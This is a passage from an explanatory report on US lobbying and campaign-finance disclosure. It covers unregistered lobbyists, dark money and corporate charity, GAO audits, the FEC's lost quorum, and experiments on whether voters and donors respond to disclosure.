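A lawful explanation is also possible. A former senator might attract clients with his name, advise them on strategy, and leave all the calls to registered colleagues, adding a great deal of lobbying revenue without meeting the definition of a lobbyist. Firms might also hire insiders when business is already growing. Draca checked for this by looking at four half-years on either side of a change in staff, and the change in revenue looked more like a jump than a gradual rise. That makes a pre-existing trend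 less likely, though a firm could still hire a former senator because it had just won a contract it needed him for.

Whichever explanation is right, the revenue in this study had been reported. The public could see that the client had paid the firm, but not that a former senator was working on the account. That omission may matter little to a voter who wants to know how much an industry spends, but it matters more to a reporter trying to work out why a particular committee became receptive.

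### Why registrations fell after 2007

The number of registered lobbyists began to fall soon after Congress passed HLOGA in 2007. In Draca's data, about 500 lobbyists a year appeared in the filings for the first time between 2000 and 2007, and between 100 and 500 a year appeared for the last time. From 2008, the number appearing for the last time rose to almost 800 a year, well above the number of new lobbyists. Inflation-adjusted spending nevertheless kept rising until 2010.

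One explanation is that lobbyists kept working but stopped registering. HLOGA's extra reports had made registration more burdensome. In 2009 the Obama administration also restricted the hiring of former lobbyists, which gave anyone hoping for a government job a new reason not to register. Draca found that the number of never-registered former staffers at lobbying firms rose from around 50 in 2007 to more than 120 by the end of 2014. Of the 20 unregistered former members of Congress he identified, 17 had joined their firms in 2011 or 2012.

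A less suspicious explanation is that firms tidied up their lists. Before each listed lobbyist had to file contribution reports, a careful firm might have listed everyone who had ever sat in on a meeting, including junior associates. The requirement gave firms a reason to remove anyone who barely lobbied, which would have made the register shorter and more accurate. A third possibility is that there was less work, especially after 2010, but that fits poorly with the earlier departures, which came while spending was still growing.

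The rise in unregistered staffers is inconclusive because Draca counted only people who had never registered, not those who had left the register. A better test would check whether a firm's revenue falls when one of its lobbyists deregisters, as it should if the person really stops lobbying. Draca considered this test but abandoned it because finding the formal deregistrations would have required inspecting the forms of thousands of lobbyists by hand.

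The American states offer more evidence because their lobbying laws differ and change at different times. The political scientist James Strickland found that stricter state laws can lower the number of lobbyists who register. This is a problem for reformers if lobbyists are evading registration, but the drop could also reflect the removal of unnecessary registrations. The finding suggests that legislators should be careful about the order in which they tighten the rules. HLOGA added duties for registrants but left the 20 percent threshold alone, so it made registering more burdensome without making it harder to avoid.

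### Money that passes through nonprofits and charities

The original source of campaign money can also go undisclosed. When a company gives to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit or to a trade association, organized under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, the gift has to be disclosed only if the company earmarks it for electoral activity (Shanor, McDonnell and Werner, *Corporate Political Power*, 2021). Super PACs backed by the AI industry have also taken money from nonprofits.

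The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, estimated that dark money in the 2024 federal elections was about $1.9 billion, nearly twice the 2020 figure. Any such total is uncertain because researchers have to trace some of the money through several organisations, and it leaves out spending that never appears in an election report.

Companies can also pay for campaigns that look like spontaneous public protest, a practice known as astroturfing. A public relations firm recruits citizens to write to their representatives, and no federal rule requires the company to report the campaign or its cost. Trade associations don't have to report their members, so a company can support an industry's lobbying without appearing in the association's filings.

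A company that uses these routes gives up some control over how the money is spent, and a trade association made up of rivals may struggle to agree on a position. An open contribution can earn a politician's gratitude, as the field experiment on donors and meetings suggested, and it shows investors that the company has allies in office. Shanor and colleagues therefore assume that most companies would rather give openly if politicians will take the money.

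Corporate charity is even harder to recognise as political spending. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that the charitable foundations of large American companies gave more to charities in a representative's district when the representative gained a seat on a committee that mattered to the company. The paper estimated that about 6 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would be about two and a half times companies' PAC contributions and about 35 percent of federal lobbying spending.

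Foundations list their grants in public tax returns, but the returns don't show whether a company's foundation gave $50,000 to a children's hospital to support the hospital or to influence the representative who attends the hospital's annual dinner. The LDA covers only a small part of this giving. It requires lobbyists to report payments to an organisation that an official controls or that bears an official's name, and the hospital fits neither description. Researchers could detect politically motivated giving as a pattern across thousands of grants, but a reader who found one grant would have no good reason to suspect it.

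### Where companies with poor reputations put their money

If disclosure has any effect, companies that politicians are embarrassed to be associated with should be the first to move to less visible channels. Amanda Shanor, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Timothy Werner tested this in two studies.

Shanor and colleagues studied large American companies in the S&P 500 from 1999 to 2009. During that period, which ended before *Citizens United*, PAC contributions and lobbying were the two main channels for corporate political activity, and both left records. The researchers treated PAC money as traceable because the record names the politician who received it. They measured how traceable each company's political activity was by dividing its PAC contributions by the sum of its PAC contributions and lobbying costs. A company whose PAC gave $200,000 and which spent $800,000 on lobbying would score 0.2.

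They measured reputation with scores from KLD, a research firm that listed each company's strengths and concerns in seven areas, including the environment, employee relations and product quality. They also accounted for size, profits, industry, press coverage, past political spending and whether the company was a large federal contractor. The table gives their main results. A standard deviation measures how widely the scores were spread.

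| Comparison | Difference in the traceable share |
|---|---|
| Companies one standard deviation above the average reputation, against those one below | About 25% higher |
| The same company, if its reputation rises one standard deviation above the average | About 14% higher |
| Companies with few recorded concerns, against those with many | About 40% higher |
| The same company, if its concerns rise one standard deviation above the average | About 17% lower |

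Recorded strengths made no significant difference, so companies seem to change channels in response to a bad reputation but not an especially good one. The traceable share also fell in election years, when an unpopular donor can do a candidate the most harm, and rose when Republicans controlled Congress. Shanor and colleagues think Republican voters are less troubled by ties to business.

The shift is modest in dollars. The average score was about 0.19, so about $187,000 of every $1 million a company spent on the two channels went through its PAC. A 17 percent fall would reduce that to about $155,000.

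A weakness of the score is that it drops whenever lobbying grows, even if the PAC gives as much as before and every politician accepts the money. A company accused of polluting a river may face new bills and investigations, and will probably hire more lobbyists to deal with them. Shanor and colleagues acknowledge that their main results are correlations. One of their further checks used consumer boycotts as a sudden harm to a company's reputation, but a boycott may also give the company more to lobby about.

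Their second study avoids much of this problem by examining only one channel, personal contributions, of which it covers 17,314 from the chief executives of companies in the sample. Campaigns must make their best efforts to report each donor's employer. In about 13 percent of cases, the filing either gave no employment information or named a different job and employer. One campaign described Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, as a "Business Executive". Another listed Steve Ballmer as chief executive of a software trade association instead of Microsoft. A third listed the head of a company worth $7 billion as a "Race Car Owner".

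Each donor's name was still in the record, so anyone who knew who Eisner was could make the connection, but a search for contributions from Disney employees would miss him. Shanor and colleagues argue that donors and campaigns used these gaps to obscure ties to problematic companies. Some of the 13 percent must be ordinary carelessness, but carelessness alone would not explain why the gaps are linked to the company's reputation. Under the proposed fix, executives' contributions would carry a standard code for the company, so a vague job title could no longer hide where they work.

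Shanor and colleagues make the stronger claim that politicians refuse or return traceable money from disreputable donors. Neither study measures refusals directly. Better evidence comes from earlier work by McDonnell and Werner, who found that politicians refunded more contributions to companies after consumer boycotts. Boycotted companies also won fewer government contracts and were invited to testify before Congress less often. The increase in refunds was smaller for companies that mainly supported Republicans, which fits the first study. By 2020, every Democratic presidential candidate had promised to turn down corporate PAC money.

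This is some of the most encouraging evidence for supporters of disclosure. A politician who returns a cheque because an opponent might find it in the FEC's database is responding to disclosure, and may be doing so before anyone has looked. The pressure also falls more on the politician than on the donor, which weakens the worry that disclosure mainly silences would-be donors.

The same evidence also supports the opposing view. A politician can return a company's cheque and still meet its lobbyist, because no LDA report will name the politician. So the companies whose influence voters would most want to know about are the most likely to use channels that voters cannot see. Press attention may make this worse, since in the comparisons between companies, those that appeared more often in the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* had a lower traceable share.

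If disclosure leads a company to replace open contributions with hidden lobbying, the company loses a little influence when contributions buy access that lobbying alone does not. If lobbying works just as well, the company keeps its influence. Shanor and colleagues lean towards the first view, and they would narrow the reporting gap by making companies name the legislators and regulators they meet.

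*Citizens United* made more secretive channels available soon after the first study ended. Two accidental disclosures showed Shanor and colleagues some of the companies that used them. One exposed secret corporate funders of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, and the other exposed donors to the Republican Governors Association. The traceable share was 50 percent lower for the council's funders than for other companies, and 32 percent lower for the association's donors. Companies that relied heavily on lobbying were thus also more likely to give in secret. If a reform closed only one of these channels, much of the money might move to another that the same companies already use.

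### What the auditors of lobbying reports can check

Congress requires GAO, its audit office, to examine lobbying reports every year. For the audit published in June 2026, GAO took a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. It interviewed the lobbyists and asked them for documents to back up what they had reported.

| Item in the report | Estimated share with documents confirming all of it |
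|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| General issue areas | 87% |
| Lobbying of the Senate | 84% |
| Lobbying of the House | 82% |
| Federal agencies lobbied | 81% |
| Names of individual lobbyists | 80% |

The margins of error are up to 10 percentage points, and up to 14 for agencies. A missing document doesn't prove that a report was wrong, since lobbyists aren't required to keep one. On the whole, people who file seem to do so fairly accurately. Of the 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's question, 85 said the quarterly report was very easy or somewhat easy to complete.

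Compliance was worst for the disclosure of lobbyists' previous jobs. An estimated 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed that a listed lobbyist had once held a senior government post or worked for Congress. This omission is serious because a past job on a committee's staff is one of the few clues to which officials will take the lobbyist's call.

GAO can check some items better than others. It compared lobbyists' contribution reports with the FEC's database and estimated that 7 percent of the reports left out at least one contribution. It checked lobbyists' previous jobs against firms' websites and a commercial database. But no independent record exists of affiliated organisations, the outside groups that help to fund and direct a client's lobbying, so GAO had to rely on what lobbyists told it. The law also does not require GAO to determine whether a report covers all the lobbying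 that took place.

The audit itself improved some reports. Lobbyists amended nine of the 101 after GAO pointed out possible errors or told them about the review. Three of those corrections came before the interview, so a few lobbyists apparently check their reports more carefully when they know someone else will. Lobbyists also corrected all 14 contribution reports in which GAO found something missing, though one correction was only partial.

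Unregistered lobbyists have no such reason to worry, because GAO's audits leave them out. The law doesn't require GAO to look for people who should have registered but didn't. If LaPira and Thomas are roughly right, the high scores in the table apply to only about half of the people who lobby in Washington.

### What happens to lobbyists who do not file

When a registered lobbyist misses a report, the Clerk of the House or the Secretary of the Senate sends a written notice. If the lobbyist hasn't responded properly after 60 days, that officer refers the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. The office contacts the lobbyist, waits another 60 days, and then decides whether to go to court. A civil case can bring a penalty of up to $200,000 for each violation, and a criminal conviction can bring up to five years in prison.

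By December 2025 the office had received 12,391 referrals for reports due over the previous ten years. Registered lobbyists and firms now file more than 100,000 quarterly and contribution reports a year. If earlier years were similar, about one report in a hundred led to a referral. In about 46 percent of the referred cases, the lobbyist had since filed. Many of the unresolved cases concern people who no longer work for the firm. The office closes about a tenth of its cases because it can't find the lobbyist.

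Quarterly reports matter most because they describe the lobbying itself. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) counted 3,566 referrals for missing quarterly reports between 2015 and 2024. About 63 percent of those referrals were unresolved.

GAO reported in its latest audit that enforcement actions have generally increased, but these actions include emails, letters and phone calls. The US Attorney's Office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025. The office had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and assigned lawyers as needed. Its full-time investigator had retired. Officials told GAO that their resources were adequate.

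The office began sending automatic emails in 2025, and officials say that lobbyists generally answer them faster than letters or calls. The emails may work on forgetful filers, but the system is unlikely to catch someone who has decided that registering isn't worth it, because a case starts only when a registered lobbyist misses a deadline.

The European Court of Auditors found a similar gap in its 2024 review of the EU Transparency Register. It judged the register's information useful but limited. Lobbyists had to register before scheduled meetings with the most senior officials, but not before unplanned conversations, phone calls or meetings with more junior staff. An organisation could also avoid giving details of its funding by declaring that it represented only its own interests or those of its members. The main sanction is removal from the register and the resulting loss of access,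 which is a mild penalty for a company that deals mostly with junior staff.

### A campaign-finance regulator without a quorum

The FEC has stronger formal powers, but for most of 2025 and 2026 it could not use them because it lacked a quorum. No party may hold more than three of its six seats, and it needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a penalty, so even a full commission can do either only when members of both parties agree. Greenwood (2026) notes in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that critics have long called the agency ineffective because its deliberations so often end in partisan deadlock.

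The FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. With fewer than four members, it could not hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions. A third Republican left some months later to run for Congress, leaving two Democrats. The gap lasted through the 2026 campaign, which CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* described that October as projected to be the most expensive on record.

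The president nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026, but the Senate Rules Committee did not approve them until December 1. By then the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 cases, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Nearly a third, around 100, were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The agency was also losing experienced staff. The full Senate was due to vote on both nominees on the evening of December 7 and seemed likely to confirm them.

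In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a statement released just before the vote, the reform group Issue One compared the new members to a referee returning to the field. The group added that a referee can enforce only existing rules, and that those rules let wealthy interests spend millions through dark money groups.

With a quorum of only four commissioners, two Democrats and two Republicans, the FEC could open an investigation only if all four agreed, so any one of them could block it. A full commission of six could go ahead over two objections.

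The FEC's staff kept processing and publishing campaign reports throughout, so voters and reporters could still look up who had given to a candidate. The staff also flagged missing data and contributions that seemed to exceed the limits, but a campaign that ignored their questions knew that the commission could not fine it, at least for the time being. In the 1970s the agency went further and audited randomly chosen House campaigns, which had some effect on later elections.

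## Whether voters use the information

Voters could use campaign finance reports as a shortcut for judging a policy or as evidence of a candidate's character. Someone who knows nothing about a ballot measure on car insurance, but hears that insurers are paying for the "yes" campaign, can guess that the measure favors insurers. If a candidate files reports late, or benefits from groups with secret donors, a voter may decide that the candidate is careless or has something to hide, regardless of what those donors want.

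When the Supreme Court defends disclosure as information for voters, as it did in *Buckley*, it usually means that voters can use a candidate's funders as a shortcut to the candidate's positions. The law professor Abby Wood (2021), in *Learning from Campaign Finance Information*, argues that this view is too narrow because voters also learn from disclosure whether a candidate is trustworthy and competent. She wants advertisements to carry a notice when their funders are secret. Montana already requires one that reads "this communication is funded by anonymous sources".

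Only the shortcut deals directly with industry influence, since voters can use it to learn which industry backs a candidate. Evidence of character shows that a candidate broke a rule or tolerated secrecy, but a candidate can follow every rule and still get most of her money from one industry.

### Five insurance measures in California

In 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures about car insurance. Two promised discounts for good drivers, three limited lawyers' contingency fees, and one of those three also introduced no-fault insurance. Neither major party was aligned with any of them, so voters could not use party labels to choose. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million, trial lawyers $15 million and consumer activists $2 million. Some of the insurers' money went to organisations that looked like consumer groups.

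Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters about what the measures would do and where the insurance industry stood on them. People who knew little about the measures but knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed people, with a gap of under three percentage points on every measure. For people who knew neither, the gap ranged from 8 to 49 points.

The match was so close partly because of how Lupia scored knowledge. The blogger jbroad re-examined the original data 25 years later and found that respondents who left a box blank earned a point whenever the right answer was "no", while those who ticked "don't know" earned nothing. In a simulation of plausible guessing, these rules counted more than half of the people as well informed. The table shows the gaps after jbroad counted only ticked boxes and subtracted a point for each wrong answer.

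| Gap in voting, in percentage points, from well-informed people who knew the industry's position | Prop. 100 | Prop. 101 | Prop. 103 | Prop. 104 | Prop. 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly informed, knew the industry's position | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Well informed, did not know it | 22 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| Poorly informed, did not know it | 31 | 11 | 36 | 18 | 35 |

Lupia's pattern still holds, but less strongly. On all five measures, knowing where the insurers stood brought people's votes closer to those of the best-informed voters than knowing what the measures did. The result is less stable under a stricter definition of "well informed", and it reverses for Proposition 103. Lupia also could not assign knowledge at random, so people who knew the insurers' position may have followed the campaign more closely in other ways.

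The political economist David Primo raises a different objection in *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*, a review for the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association that defends donors' privacy. Lupia tested whether people knew the industry's position, not whether they had learned it from campaign finance records. Primo thinks the positions of insurers and trial lawyers would have been obvious anyway. For example, the state's official ballot pamphlet printed arguments about which side had written which measure. He is probably right about the insurers' own statements. But the names of the insurer-funded "consumer" groups would have misled voters who relied on them, and a record of who paid the groups could have corrected the mistake.

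The shortcut also fails if a voter doesn't know what the donor wants. Primo's review describes experiments in which Broockman and colleagues found that people tend to assume unfamiliar interest groups agree with them. A voter who favours redistribution might like her representative more after learning that Americans for Prosperity, which opposes redistribution, gave the representative a perfect score. Politically knowledgeable people made the same kind of mistake, although Boudreau and MacKenzie found that donor information helped knowledgeable voters and sometimes led less knowledgeable ones to vote against their own interests. Most people can guess what an insurance company wants from an insurance law, but a donor list of little-known individuals and committees is much harder to interpret.

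### Advertisements that name their donors

Dowling and Wichowsky tested disclosure by showing people different versions of an outside group's attack advertisement. The attack was less effective when the advertisement listed the group's five largest donors. Lesenyie ran a similar experiment on a ballot measure and found that support fell when an advertisement named a corporation as the main funder of the organisation behind it.

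Ridout, Franz and Fowler found that people trusted groups that kept their donors secret more than they trusted candidates who ran advertisements with the legally required disclaimer, unless someone pointed out the secrecy. That gives a company with a poor reputation a reason to pay for advertisements through an unknown group. In a later experiment, they and Rhodes described an election to respondents and told some that a group supporting one candidate was a "dark money" group. Support for that candidate fell, but by less when respondents also knew the candidates' parties. In that experiment and another by Dowling and Wichowsky, negative advertising by dark money or other outside groups produced a backlash of 11 to 13 points.

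Primo considers this kind of effect a distortion. A viewer who dismisses an advertisement because an oil company paid for it may be dismissing something true, and the Supreme Court has never accepted backlash against a speaker as a reason for disclosure. A supporter of disclosure would answer that an oil company's stake in a climate bill is a good reason to doubt its claims about the bill. A fall in support cannot settle the disagreement because it does not show whether people ended up closer to the choice they would have made with full information. Lupia tried to measure that, although his comparison had flaws.

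Voters also weigh donor information against everything else they know. Robinson (2023) gave respondents more information about each contest, including the candidates' parties, and found little evidence that campaign finance information changed their choices. Respondents did prefer a candidate or ballot campaign with mostly in-state donors, but that preference concerns where the money came from rather than who gave it.

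### Secrecy and late filings in a primary

Candidates in a primary share a party label, so evidence of character should matter more there. Wood ran two survey experiments about primaries for an open state senate seat.

In 2015 she gave 504 people a description of two candidates. Julia Johnson shared the respondent's political views, and Pearl Conley was 20 points away on a 100-point ideology scale. Some respondents, chosen at random, also saw grades from "nonpartisan transparency advocates". Johnson got a C because groups with anonymous donors supported her. Conley got an A because she and the groups backing her disclosed more than the law required. The grades lowered Johnson's favourability rating by about 9 points and raised Conley's by about 5, and stated voting intentions moved by similar amounts.

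So Johnson lost support over something legal that other people had done on her behalf. However, a C from neutral experts is also a cue about what to think, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the grade from that of the secrecy. Policy also gave respondents little reason to prefer either candidate, since those who saw no grades barely distinguished between the two.

Wood's 2019 experiment left out the grades and made policy harder to ignore. She first asked 1,490 people for their views on immigration and sex education. One to two weeks later, each person saw six pairs of imaginary candidates and chose one from each pair. The candidates' policies, careers, fundraising and filing records varied at random. This method, called conjoint analysis, estimates how much each trait changes the chance that people pick a candidate.

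| What people learned about the candidate | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Missed filing deadlines | Followed the rules | −12 points |
| Left contributions out of reports | Followed the rules | −12 points |
| Discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors | Had such support | +6 points |
| Posted a map of donors by zip code | Followed the rules | +3 points |

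The penalty for breaking the rules stayed between 10 and 14 points as the candidate's policies moved further from the respondent's own, though Wood had few cases of complete disagreement. The penalty was 14 points among Democrats and 9 among Republicans. This suggests that people care about compliance even when they can also judge a candidate on policy.

Voters were less good at judging how serious a violation was. A late report hurt a candidate as much as an unreported contribution, although a late report may be an office mistake and an unreported contribution may conceal a donor. Because voters don't make this distinction, Wood recommends that regulators avoid heavy public penalties for minor violations. The experiment also provides little evidence about how voters respond to industry money. A candidate who openly took most of her money from drug companies and filed every report on time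 would have passed both the compliance test and the dark money test.

### What people read when they have a choice

Wood gave her respondents the facts, but most voters would have to look for them. Primo tested whether people would bother to look, in an experiment for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that litigates against such disclosure rules. The institute's lawyers wrote sidebars for the published report, including one about a federal lawsuit against Florida's rules that was filed in the same month as Primo's survey of Florida voters.

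In *Full Disclosure*, Primo (2011) presented 1,066 registered voters with an imaginary ballot measure on taxes and illegal immigration and randomly divided them into three groups. One group voted straight away. Another could first open any of ten newspaper pieces, a voter guide and two campaign advertisements. The third had the same choices plus two articles with information about donors.

About 40 percent of the people who could open something opened nothing. In the third group, 32 percent opened the voter guide, but only 7 or 8 percent opened each of the donor articles, and 10 percent opened at least one. Primo concludes that voters have little interest in disclosure. Few people opened "Elite Donors Fuel Ballot Initiatives", which supports that conclusion because they could see from the headline that the article was about donors. The other article was headlined "Immigration Measures Make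 Ballot", so people who skipped it could not have known that it mentioned donors.

After voting, respondents tried to identify the positions of 13 interest groups. Those who could open the donor articles got an average of 5.7 right, compared with 4.8 for respondents in each of the other groups. Because access was randomly assigned, this difference suggests that disclosure informed voters. Primo dismisses it after sorting people by what they had read. Readers of the voter guide got 6.7 right, and reading a donor article as well made almost no difference. But respondents chose what to read, so this second comparison is not randomized, and people who open a voter guide may know more about politics to begin with.

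A better reason to doubt the success is that something other than reading the articles, perhaps chance, must account for at least part of the difference. If only a tenth of the group read a donor article, each of those readers would have needed about nine extra correct answers to raise the whole group's average by 0.9. Added to the 4.8 that people got right without the articles, that makes almost 14 correct answers out of a possible 13. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what people learn from reading donor information, though it is much better evidence that few of them read it.

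As a rough calculation, suppose that 10 percent of voters learn that a candidate has broken the filing rules, and that the news makes each of them 12 points less likely to choose her, as in Wood's experiment. Her overall support would fall by 1.2 points, enough to change the result only in a close race. Even 10 percent may be too high, since most voters would have to look harder for the news than Primo's respondents, who had the articles one click away.

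Most voters rely on reporters and campaigns for information from disclosure, and Primo cites evidence that reporters seldom provide it. Of more than 1,000 articles, guides and other items about Colorado's 2006 ballot measures, 4.8 percent mentioned such information. La Raja studied 194 newspapers between 2002 and 2004 and found that they published an average of about three stories a year each on state campaign finance, less than a fifth of which were analysis. Campaigns have a stronger motive because they can use a rival's donors in advertisements, and in one New York congressional race, money from the AI industry itself became an issue. A single well-funded advertisement could reach far more people than the FEC's database does. But campaigns will choose the donors who embarrass their opponents, so voters who rely on them get a selective account.

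### The random audits of 1976

The best evidence from a real election comes from random audits of House campaigns, which the FEC began for administrative reasons. When Congress created the FEC after the Watergate scandal, some of its first auditors came from GAO, where they had audited every Senate campaign. The House was too large for that, so they decided to audit 10 percent of its seats, chosen by computer. Wood and the political scientist Christian Grose describe this history in *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). The FEC adopted the plan in November 1976, too late for candidates to have run cleaner campaigns in anticipation of it.

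Of the House members audited, 43 percent had violations. These ranged from misstatements and hidden records to illegal or excessive contributions, according to Kredell's report on a 2017 talk by Wood and Grose. Because members were chosen for audit at random, violations were presumably just as common among those who were not audited, but nobody exposed them. This made it possible to separate the effect of exposure from the other ways in which careless or dishonest politicians differ from their colleagues.

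Wood and Grose, writing for the political science site Good Authority, put the cost of an exposed violation at about 5 percentage points of the vote in the member's next general election. They could not simply compare exposed violators with hidden ones, because they had no way to identify the hidden ones. They used a method called two-stage least squares, which in its simplest form works like this:

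cost of an exposed violation = (average vote share of unaudited members − average vote share of audited members) ÷ share of audited members with violations

If audited members as a whole had done 2.15 points worse than the rest, for example, the estimate would be that a violation lowered a member's vote by 2.15 ÷ 0.43, or 5 points. This simple calculation assumes that a clean audit did not affect the vote, which is doubtful here. The FEC told journalists that the audits were routine but did not release the list of seats it had drawn, and Wood and Grose suspect that some voters took an audit as a sign of wrongdoing. If each clean audit had lowered a member's vote by one point, the true effect of a violation would be about 3.7 points instead of 5.

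The estimates also changed considerably over the course of the research. In 2015 Wood and Grose reported preliminary results in *Transparency and the Federal Election Commission* showing that audited candidates did better than others whatever the auditors found, and that those with no violations did better still. The reported loss for violators was between 7.75 and 14.5 percent at the 2017 talk and about 5 points a year later. The 2018 analysis deserves the most weight because it accounted for more factors, including the member's previous vote share and the challenger's strength. But a tenth of the House is only about 44 seats, and 43 percent of those is about 19, so a few unusual races could have changed the result considerably. Some voters could not have known the audit findings in time, because the FEC released 83 of its 106 random congressional audits in 1978 and did not finish the rest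 until 1979.

Audited members behaved as though they expected voters to punish them. On average they made one more trip to their districts than other members, and those with violations made three more. Kredell also reports that members with violations were 10 percent more likely to retire. If that means 10 percentage points, it is about two extra retirements among 19 members. Retirements could also affect the estimate of lost votes, because members who expected to lose many votes might have decided not to run.

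Voters may react less strongly today. The audits came soon after Watergate, when people were unusually alert to campaign finance violations, and partisan loyalties have grown stronger since. Scott Basinger studied the four decades that followed and found no link between campaign finance scandals and vote share, although he had no random audits to work with. Wood and Grose still think voters would punish violations.

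The audits exposed politicians who had broken campaign finance law, not politicians who depended on an industry. A member of the energy committee could have taken the legal maximum from every oil company's PAC, reported each cheque correctly and passed the audit. The 5-point loss is good evidence that some voters respond to official findings of misconduct, but much weaker evidence that they would respond to a correct and complete list of donors, which is what disclosure normally gives them.

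The programme did not last, because the people it audited controlled the FEC's budget. At oversight hearings, some members of Congress complained that the audits were a nuisance and questioned random selection. Senior members with violations were among the opponents, and Congress withdrew the money. In 1979 it also removed the statutory requirement for audits and field investigations, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The FEC's *Authorized Committee Audit Reports* explains that the agency now audits a candidate's committee when the committee appears to fall short of "substantial compliance" with the law. California's campaign finance regulator uses random audits, holding the draw in public and posting the names on its website so that a candidate can show she was picked by chance.

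## Whether donors, officials, investors and rival groups respond

Few voters look up donor records, but donors know that an employer or neighbour could, which may be enough to deter them from giving. Supporters of disclosure hope it will restrain companies seeking favours, while critics fear it will silence ordinary donors. Researchers have mostly tested this deterrent effect on people who give modest sums.

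### Small donors and their neighbours

After a 2008 campaign to end same-sex marriage in California, a website called eightmaps.com used state records to map the campaign's donors, with their names and the amounts they gave. Some donors reported death threats, vandalism and boycotts. La Raja (2013) recounts this episode in *Political Participation and Civic Courage* to explain why an old disclosure rule might now have new effects. Donor records had been public for decades, but in paper files that few people searched.

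La Raja used a 2011 survey of 1,000 American adults to test whether publicity deters donors. Respondents said how much, from nothing to $2,500, they would consider giving to a local candidate who shared their views. Some, chosen at random, also read that names appear on the internet for every donor, for those giving over $50, or for those giving over $100, depending on the version.

The warnings did not significantly change the share of people willing to give, except among those who said their views were very different from those of their family, co-workers and neighbours. In that group, the share fell by 37 percentage points when every donor would be named. It fell by 51 points among the group's 56 politically active members, but with only about 14 of them answering each of the four versions of the question, that is a difference of roughly seven people.

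The average amount people offered also fell, from $101 to $48, when donations would be made public starting at $50, as many chose $25 or $50 instead of $100. But the average did not fall significantly when every donor would be named. La Raja suggests that a specific figure may be a stronger cue. If so, some respondents may have copied the number in the question, and fear of publicity would explain less of the drop.

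Actual contributions to state candidates fit the theory only loosely. In lower-house races, gifts of $100 or less came to 35 cents per eligible voter in states with reporting thresholds of about $50 or below and 45 cents in states with thresholds of about $100, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Partisan Interactions*, Perez-Truglia and Cruces (2017) tested how publicity affects actual campaign contributions. In May 2012 they sent letters to 91,998 people who had given an average of about $500 to a presidential campaign in the previous year. One set of letters explained how to search the FEC's records and listed the recipient's own contribution beside those of five nearby donors. Some of these letters said that no other household in the area had received one. Others said that neighbouring households had, which gave the recipient more reason to expect neighbours to look.

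Perez-Truglia and Cruces then tracked the letter recipients' contributions in FEC records until the election. In areas where 75 percent of neighbours supported one party, the letter that mentioned other households cut contributions from minority-party supporters by 41 percent and raised those from majority-party supporters by 15 percent. Both estimates adjust for letters that people threw away unread.

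These effects nearly cancel out. Suppose donors in such an area would have given $100,000, with $75,000 going to the majority party. After the letters, the majority party would get $86,250 and the minority party $14,750. The total would rise by 1 percent, but the minority party's share would fall from 25 percent to less than 15 percent. So publicity may barely change the amount of money in politics while discouraging people whose neighbours disagree with them.

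The experiment can't show how much people would give if public contribution records did not exist. Most donors already knew about the records, as 86 percent of those surveyed said contributions were public. The letters only made it seem more likely that someone nearby would look them up.

La Raja cites a 2007 survey by Carpenter in which support for disclosure dropped when the question specified that the state would post donors' names, addresses and amounts online. The drop shows discomfort, which may or may not stop anyone from giving. The Institute for Justice, the law firm that published Primo's experiment, argues that disclosure places this burden on donors to ballot campaigns for little public benefit, because a ballot measure has no candidate to corrupt. But the insurers who funded "consumer" groups in California in 1988 had reason to hide their role from voters even though no candidate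 was involved.

### Whether publicity deters large donors

An awkward conversation at work may be enough to stop someone from giving $100, since she gets almost nothing in return except satisfaction, but a company that expects a rule to bring it $100 million will put up with far more. Neither experiment tested donors with that much at stake. La Raja's respondents could propose giving at most $2,500, and almost 95 percent of the contributions they proposed were for $200 or less.

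Companies risk boycotts, and politicians return more of a company's contributions when it is boycotted, but the company can still lobby or give through a nonprofit. Someone with $100 to donate who worries about what the neighbours will think is more likely to give nothing.

Comparing states could show how large spenders react to disclosure laws. *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (Wood and Spencer 2012), an early working draft, compared states whose disclosure laws had received different grades from an independent project. It found weak evidence that stricter laws reduced attack advertisements, and some evidence that they dampened the effect of rules that made election spending easier. The data were patchy, since records of independent spending covered only 11 states from 2006 onwards and the disclosure grades skipped 2006. The article developed from the draft found that greater publicity deterred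 few donors.

The draft also roughly compares independent spending before and after *Citizens United* in twelve states that had banned independent corporate spending until the ruling and six that had not. Spending in the first group rose relative to the second by an amount that suggests the ruling roughly doubled it. The comparison does not adjust for other differences between the states, such as which offices were up for election. Still, reporting rules evidently limited spending much less than the bans had.

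Publicity probably deters a few individuals whose views are unpopular locally, but it probably has little effect on large corporate donors unless they fear a boycott. La Raja (2015) therefore suggests concentrating disclosure on big donors and finding ways to tell voters where smaller sums come from without identifying the donors. Raising the reporting threshold would lose little information about industries, since companies seldom seek influence with gifts as small as $75.

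### A laboratory election

A politician may hesitate to reward a donor if voters can see who gave money. Fang, Shapiro and Zillante (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Alternative Campaign Finance Systems*, tested this with 72 participants at Florida State University, who played candidates and donors for cash.

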